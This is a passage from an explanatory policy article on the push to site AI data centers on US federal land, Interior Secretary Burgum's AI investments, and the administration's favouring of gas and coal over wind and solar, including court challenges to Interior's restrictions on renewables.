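The Energy Department moved first, and Wright said in Washington that it had offered 16 of its sites and received 300 responses. Many of those sites have roads, security and some grid connection from their earlier use. Federal ownership settles who controls the land, but it does little to make electricity easier to find. RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) assessed 17 of the department's sites, two private data centers and three retired plants, and found that most had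 only moderate potential for powering large AI data centers.

Interior has far more land. In July 2026 its science agency, the US Geological Survey, published *Colocating artificial intelligence data centers with energy infrastructure on Federal public lands* (Whipple, Kurth and colleagues, 2026). A Geological Survey report from that year found at least 91.3 million acres of Interior land that could host data centers, about the size of Montana, according to Bot Mutiny's *Burgum AI Investments and Data Centers on Public Land* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the news organization ProPublica.

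The country was never short of land for data centers, so the 91.3 million acres matter less than the figure suggests. One of the larger current proposals, near Twin Falls, Idaho, would take 3,700 acres, and 91.3 million acres could hold more than 24,000 projects of that size. Federal land is attractive mainly because a developer deals with one owner in Washington and local people have less power to refuse.

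In September 2026, Interior's leaders gave state directors at the Bureau of Land Management three days to list suitable sites, according to *The AI Boom Comes for America's Public Lands*, from the advocacy newsletter Our Public Lands & Waters (2026). The bureau manages 245 million acres and had lost nearly half its staff during Trump's second term. By November it was reviewing applications for about 15 data centers in six western states.

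The bureau hurried its first approval. In June 2026 it cleared a 167-megawatt data center on 88.5 acres near Boulder City, Nevada, where it had earlier approved a 19-megawatt solar farm. According to *Data Center Doug wants to "manufacture intelligence" on your public lands* (Groetzinger, 2026), it declared the two projects "substantially the same" and reused the solar farm's environmental review, with no public comment period. Groetzinger works for the Center for Western Priorities, a conservation group that opposes the policy. But the bureau's comparison is hard to defend on any view of the policy, because a solar farm produces electricity and a data center consumes it.

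Interior's appeals board froze the approval on September 1. It found that the environmental groups and residents who had appealed were likely to show that officials had broken the law by skipping a review of the data center itself, according to *Appeal Halts Public Lands Data Center in Nevada Before Construction Begins* (2026), a statement by the Center for Biological Diversity, one of the groups that appealed. The bureau then asked to reconsider the application, and the board sent it back. On December 2 the project still faced legal and environmental scrutiny, according to KGTV's *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules* (2026). Skipping the review had delayed the developer by at least five months.

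There is a broader legal doubt about the other applications. The 1976 law that governs the bureau's land lists what it can grant rights-of-way for, including pipelines, power lines and roads, but the list does not include data centers. In *Is the Trump administration illegally authorizing data centers on public land?*, Groetzinger (2026) argues that the bureau would have to rely on a catch-all for facilities "in the public interest", which no court has applied to this kind of project, and that it should use leases instead. The bureau could answer that Congress wrote the catch-all for technologies it did not foresee, and a court may have to decide.

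Burgum has kept promoting data centers. In August 2026 he told an audience in Pennsylvania that the benefits outweigh the challenges and that Interior's job was to "find communities that support that", Groetzinger reported. The bureau approved the project on federal land near Boulder City after the city refused to have it on city land. Burgum has also called concern about water use a "red herring" and blamed "foreign source dark money" for local opposition. In October he made the case for data centers in Fairbanks, where some had called for caution because of worries about how to power as many as 15 data centers proposed in Alaska, according to *In Fairbanks, Interior Secretary Burgum touts deregulation and data centers* (Herbert, 2026).

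### Burgum's AI investments

In *Trump Official Who Wants Data Centers on Public Lands* (ProPublica, November 2026), Olalde reported that much of Burgum's wealth is in Arthur Ventures, an investment firm he co-founded, and that $18.1 million to $64.4 million of it is in AI companies. The range is wide because disclosure forms don't require exact values. Burgum had agreed to resign his positions at the firm when he joined the cabinet, but not to give up his financial interests there. In 2025 he made between $2.5 million and $15.1 million from selling stakes in AI companies.

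The Interior Department replied that Burgum "has met his federal ethics and financial disclosure obligations", according to Bot Mutiny's summary. The department called any suggestion that his investments drive his decisions "false and completely unsupported".

Ethics lawyers told ProPublica that the holdings appear acceptable under the criminal law on conflicts of interest, which sets a high burden of proof. Under separate rules without criminal penalties, officials must avoid even the appearance of a conflict. Cynthia Brown of the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington said that Burgum's support for data centers on federal land falls under those rules. Richard Painter, former chief ethics lawyer to President George W. Bush, said the Bush administration would have required Burgum to step aside from such decisions.

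The dollar figures should be treated with caution because they come from Save Our Parks, a group that campaigns for public lands, which classified the companies by their marketing materials. Almost every software company now advertises AI, and many of them would gain little from a data center in Nevada. ProPublica's findings don't show that Burgum approved a project to help a company he partly owns. But he stands to gain from data centers while asking the public to trust his judgment that their benefits outweigh their drawbacks.

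Later that month, a dozen Democrats in Washington were moving to ban data centers on public lands or investigate whether the administration could profit from AI infrastructure deals, according to Olalde's *Democrats in Washington Move to Ban Data Centers on Public Lands* (2026).

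## Gas and coal against wind and solar

Burgum wanted the extra electricity to come mainly from gas and coal. In Washington he said the priorities, in order, were to stop closing power plants, get new gas plants running, and keep developing nuclear power for later, which he called "not the thing we need in the next twenty four months", according to Speak's transcript. He said the National Energy Dominance Council was helping produce more hydro, geothermal, nuclear, gas and coal power. He left out wind and solar, as did the White House in its AI Action Plan, E&E News noted the next day. The plan backs "dispatchable" plants and newer sources such as advanced geothermal and nuclear power, according to S&P Global's *Trump's AI action plan targets power sector reforms* (2025).

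### Baseload, dispatchable power and yearly output

Burgum calls the plants he wants to keep "baseload". To a grid engineer, the base load is the amount of power customers draw even when demand is lowest, such as at four in the morning in April. A baseload plant runs around the clock to meet it. Nuclear plants are the clearest example because they cost a lot to build and little to run. Coal and gas plants can do the same job.

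Dispatchable power is electricity that a grid operator can call on when needed. A gas turbine that runs only on the hottest afternoons is dispatchable, but it is not a baseload plant. A battery is also dispatchable for the few hours until it runs out.

Neither term describes how much electricity a plant produces in a year. A one-gigawatt nuclear plant produces about 8 terawatt-hours, a solar farm of the same capacity in a sunny state a little over 2, and the idle turbine perhaps less than 1. The solar farm therefore saves more fuel, but the turbine is more valuable on a January evening because it can run after dark.

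AI suits Burgum's preference for gas and coal better than most industries do, because many data centers draw nearly the same power day and night. A data center running on solar alone would need panels with several times the capacity of its demand, plus enough batteries to last until morning. But when a data center is on the grid, the plants only need to produce enough power together in each hour, so some can stop overnight, and a solar farm can let a gas plant burn less fuel at noon.

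### What China built

To support his case, Burgum cited 94 gigawatts of Chinese coal power, which China had in fact only begun building in 2024. China finished roughly 30 gigawatts of coal power that year and added about 277 gigawatts of solar and 80 gigawatts of wind. Coal plants run for more hours, so the gap in electricity is smaller, but at the rates Chinese plants usually run, that year's new wind and solar will still produce between three and four times as much electricity as its new coal plants.

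He also complained about a Wall Street Journal article that praised China's electric cars and solar industry without mentioning coal. He said two-thirds of the cars should have a bumper sticker reading "powered by coal". Coal supplied a little under 60 percent of China's electricity in 2024, and its share was falling. But China burns more coal than the rest of the world combined and keeps building coal plants, partly as backup for wind and solar. That supports Burgum's case for keeping coal plants available, but not for leaving out wind and solar. Burgum told the audience that China was "deploying everything".

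Trump has made less accurate claims. On the day of the Washington event, he promised that the United States would build as much new generating capacity that year as China, E&E News reported. China had added more than 400 gigawatts in 2024 and the United States about 50. A year later, at a White House event on nuclear power, Trump said that China makes wind turbines but mostly doesn't use them, according to Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026). China has more wind power than any other country. Burgum spoke next and did not correct him.

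### The argument over solar

In Washington, defending the ranking fell mostly to Chris Wright. One of the hosts asked why he was "so down on solar", which the host called the cheapest thing to install now that batteries were available. Wright answered that all the batteries in the United States could store five minutes of the country's power. The host said solar had supplied most of the electricity on many days in California and Texas. Wright replied that this happened on sunny summer days and was "not what matters".

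The five-minute figure is roughly right, but it is a poor test of batteries because nobody proposes to run the whole country on them. Batteries usually store some of the afternoon's solar power for the early evening, while other plants supply most of the electricity.

Wright then said that wind, solar and batteries had supplied 3 percent of the electricity on PJM's grid at this year's peak demand, but he did not say which peak he meant. PJM set a winter record on a January morning in 2025, when solar panels produce little, and reached a higher peak on a June afternoon, when they produce much more. The 3 percent also reflects how little wind and solar PJM has, because a source with few plants supplies a small share even when all of them run perfectly.

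His Texas figures are more useful because they include capacity. He said wind and solar make up 35 percent of the state's capacity but delivered 8 percent of its power at peak demand. The other 65 percent of capacity delivered 92 percent of the power. By his figures, a gigawatt of wind or solar capacity produced about a sixth as much at the peak as a gigawatt of other capacity.

Wright said that demand in Texas peaks during winter cold spells, but the state's record was set in August 2023. Solar helps a great deal on August afternoons, and batteries can cover the hours after sunset. Winter is still harder for solar and batteries because demand climbs before sunrise and a cold spell can last for days, far longer than a battery charge.

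When the host objected that Wright was talking about two weeks of the year, Wright said those were the two weeks that mattered. He cited Winter Storm Uri, the February 2021 freeze in which more than 200 Texans died. But Uri is an awkward argument for more gas power, because gas plants, which can in principle run around the clock, also failed. Federal investigators found that gas-fired units made up more than half of the generating units that failed, because equipment froze and fuel stopped arriving.

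Wright was right that a grid has to be ready for its worst hours, since cheap power in July doesn't help a household without heat in February. Peak figures are therefore a good guide to how much backup a grid needs, but not to which plants are worth building, because they leave out the cost of electricity in all the other hours and the fuel that wind and solar save. They also don't reflect how far demand could be reduced. A data center that cut its consumption for a few dozen hours a year would need much less backup, and the AI Action Plan recommends looking for ways to have large customers do this.

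The host tried once more, asking whether solar was cheaper than coal, but got no answer. By then Wright had softened his position. He said he was "pro solar" and expected it to keep growing, but wanted businesses to pay for it instead of taxpayers.

### Keeping old plants open

Wright said owners planned to close 100 gigawatts of power plants by 2030, while the country needed at least 100 gigawatts more within five to seven years. He said "the first thing to do" was to stop removing capacity. To gain 100 gigawatts, the country would have to build 200 if the closures went ahead, but only 100 if they did not.

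But an old plant already has customers, so keeping it open prevents a loss of supply without meeting any of the 100 gigawatts of new demand. Owners also tend to close plants that are losing money or need expensive repairs, so someone has to pay to keep them running.

At the White House in July 2026, Burgum said the administration had kept 35 gigawatts of coal power open over the past year, and that without it there would have been blackouts and deaths during Winter Storm Fern the previous winter. Most of the 35 gigawatts would probably have been running that winter anyway, since at the start of 2025 owners had planned to close only about 8 gigawatts of coal plants that year. Some of the plants may well have mattered on a tight grid.

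### The wait for gas turbines

Burgum's next priority was new gas plants, which Wright expected to be by far the main source of new electricity. In July 2025, E&E News reported that a new gas plant would take at least five years because of supply chain backlogs. Burgum's council was pressing turbine makers to expand. He said demand was, if anything, underestimated, but he did not say when the shortage would ease. The manufacturers had reason to be cautious because they had expanded for a gas boom around 2000 and then watched orders collapse.

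Homer City shows how quickly a large gas plant can be built when the developer has a turbine supplier from the start. The developer expects first power less than three years after announcing the plant. That is fast for a project of this size, but still longer than the 24-month window Burgum used to exclude nuclear power.

Wright also called gas the country's cheapest source of electricity. That may be true of existing plants when gas is cheap, but new ones have become expensive to build. Earlier in the decade, developers could build a large gas plant for around $1,000 per kilowatt. Homer City's price works out at about $2,300 per kilowatt, and the price of the gas plant planned for Piketon, Ohio, at about $3,600.

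### The reactors Wright promised

Wright promised in Washington that three next-generation reactors would be "critical" at Idaho National Laboratory the following summer, meaning that each would sustain its own nuclear chain reaction.

Four companies met the July 4, 2026 deadline. Antares Nuclear was first, in Idaho in early June. Valar Atomics was next, at a state energy lab in Utah, according to Nuclear News' *Valar’s Ward 250 reaches criticality in Utah* (2026). Deployable Energy and Aalo Atomics then started their reactors in Idaho, according to EnergyTech's *Happy Birthday, America*. Aalo met the deadline at 12:20 a.m. on July 4. Three of the four were in Idaho, so Wright kept his promise exactly.

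None of the four reactors was producing electricity. They ran at what the Department of Energy (2026) calls zero power, meaning a chain reaction with almost no output. The Washington Examiner's *First reactor in Trump pilot program hits milestone* (2026) quotes John Wagner, who directs the Idaho laboratory, on the Antares test: "This is not electricity generation". The pilot reactors are for testing, and a company that wants to sell power needs a license from a different agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Antares expects to generate electricity in 2027 and to put reactors on military bases in 2028. Aalo aims to power data centers. Wright had said the industry would need government help for about ten years, so Burgum was right not to count on nuclear power in the near term.

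### The quickest sources

If a gas plant takes three to five years to build and a reactor takes longer, most of what a developer can start and finish within two years is wind, solar and batteries. They made up more than 80 percent of the capacity added in the United States in 2024, according to government figures that Schonhardt and Hiar cited. That percentage shows what developers were able to build, but it overstates how much electricity they added, because a gigawatt of solar produces much less in a year than a gigawatt of gas can, and batteries produce none.

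Jesse Jenkins, an energy researcher at Princeton, told Schonhardt and Hiar that Burgum and the administration were "actively blocking" cheap power that was ready to build. He called this the biggest single threat to America's ability to shape the future of AI. Eric Gimon of Energy Innovation, a climate policy think tank, said that anyone who prioritized speed should focus on clean power, even if they didn't care about the climate. John Ketchum, who runs NextEra Energy, warned of shortages if the country took renewables "off the table". His company is one of the largest builders of wind and solar farms, so he had money at stake.

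Aaron Bartnick, a former Biden White House official, said the country would do better in the AI race with the policies Burgum had followed as governor of North Dakota. The state gets about 40 percent of its electricity from wind and other renewables.

Schonhardt and Hiar asked the Interior Department why the administration was canceling clean energy projects if the country needed power to win. Spady, the department's spokesperson, did not answer that either, but wrote that Burgum would keep stressing "the importance of reliable, affordable power". Jenkins had objected to the government stopping companies that want to build wind and solar. Reliability is a good argument against relying on those sources alone, but he had not proposed that. Adding a solar farm does not make a grid less reliable if the grid already has enough gas plants for its worst hour.

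### Interior's restrictions on wind and solar

On July 15, 2025, the day Burgum spoke in Pittsburgh, his department circulated a memo on wind and solar projects. According to Husch Blackwell's *New U.S. Department of the Interior Review Procedures* (2025), the memo lists 68 kinds of decision that must go to the deputy secretary and then to Burgum, including environmental assessments, leases and endangered species permits, and a catch-all covers any others. Gas and coal projects are not subject to this rule. Two days later the department announced the change under the title *Interior Ends Preferential Treatment for Unreliable, Subsidy-Dependent Wind and Solar Energy* (2025).

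Wright told the Washington audience the following week that he and Burgum were "not here to tell anyone what to build and what not to build", but to clear roadblocks so that investors and consumers could decide. However, Burgum had just gained a personal veto over wind and solar projects that need his department's approval.

Interior's Fish and Wildlife Service then barred wind and solar developers from a website that shows which protected species live near a site. Burgum also ordered officials to weigh a project's "capacity density", the energy it produces per acre, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Developments in Renewable Energy* (2026). A wind farm scores badly on that measure even if the land between its turbines is used for grazing cattle. The restrictions slowed projects on private as well as public land, according to the Sabin Center's *Federal Court Enjoins DOI’s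 Anti-Renewable Actions in Renew Northeast v. DOI* (2026). The center, part of Columbia Law School, filed a brief against the government in the case.

A study by the consulting firm Charles River Associates gives the best available estimate of the damage. It found that the restrictions had caused the cancellation of about 57 gigawatts of projects or put them at serious risk of cancellation or delay beyond 2029, according to Canary Media's *US judge halts Trump admin’s blockade on new wind and solar projects*. That figure includes projects that are only at risk, so the eventual loss could be much smaller. But it is more than half of the 100 gigawatts that Wright said the country needed.

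On April 21, 2026, Judge Casper of the federal district court in Massachusetts blocked the memo, the website ban, the density rule and two related actions while the case continued. She found that Interior had probably broken the law by changing its procedures without an adequate explanation. The exception was the density rule, which she held was adequately justified but conflicted with the law on offshore energy. Burgum defended his department's actions before a House panel that week, according to E&E News' *Judge blocks Trump admin’s actions targeting wind and solar*.

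The order protects only one of the groups that sued and the members of the others, so Interior could keep applying the rules to everyone else. The government appealed on June 17, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Renew Northeast v. U.S. Department of the Interior*. That same week, in a separate case, Interior dropped its appeal of another judge's December 2025 ruling that struck down Trump's freeze on new wind approvals, Farah and Clark (2026) reported in *States claim victory as Trump admin ends wind court fight*.

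### Some movement on solar, little on wind

By March 2026, Interior had already begun to consider some solar projects again, but most of the wind farms under review on federal land during the Biden years had dropped out of the process, according to *Interior bends on solar, but wind energy on public lands remains stalled* (Stevenson, 2026). In July, the Bureau of Land Management agreed to start an environmental review of a solar farm in Nevada, but it may not decide until June 2028, according to *BLM advances solar project despite Trump’s permitting squeeze* (Stevenson, 2026). That is close to the two-to-four-year federal wait that Burgum had complained about in Washington. The bureau had approved the data center near Boulder City without a new review a month before it agreed to review the solar farm.

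By then the Pentagon had become the main obstacle for wind farms on land. It checks whether turbines interfere with military operations, a review that used to be routine. On October 22, 2026, it cleared its first projects under a deal between the White House and senators on a permitting bill. The deal covered about 30 of roughly 300 stalled wind farms, according to WindAction's *Pentagon clears wind farms in permitting reform push*, a repost of a Bloomberg report. Three weeks later, a Pentagon official told a court that about 400 projects were waiting and that he lacked the staff to review them, according to DiGangi's *Around 400 onshore wind projects await DOD action, official tells court* (2026).

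Also in October, the Justice Department asked judges to revoke Interior's earlier approvals of offshore wind farms, including 2.2 gigawatts off Maryland and 2.6 gigawatts off New England. Together, those two would have more capacity than Homer City. Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democratic sponsor of the Senate permitting bill, said, "This is how you blow up a permitting deal" (DiGangi, 2026, *DOJ moves to revoke offshore wind permits, potentially threatening Senate permitting bill*).

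The deal survived, and the Senate passed the bill in November. Boudreau (2026) writes in *Senate clears permitting reform after a bitter split among greens* that it could speed up solar farms, power lines and gas pipelines. Wind developers have less reason to expect faster approval while the same officials decide on their permits. Trump had said in July, with Burgum standing behind him, that he hoped to approve no wind farms.
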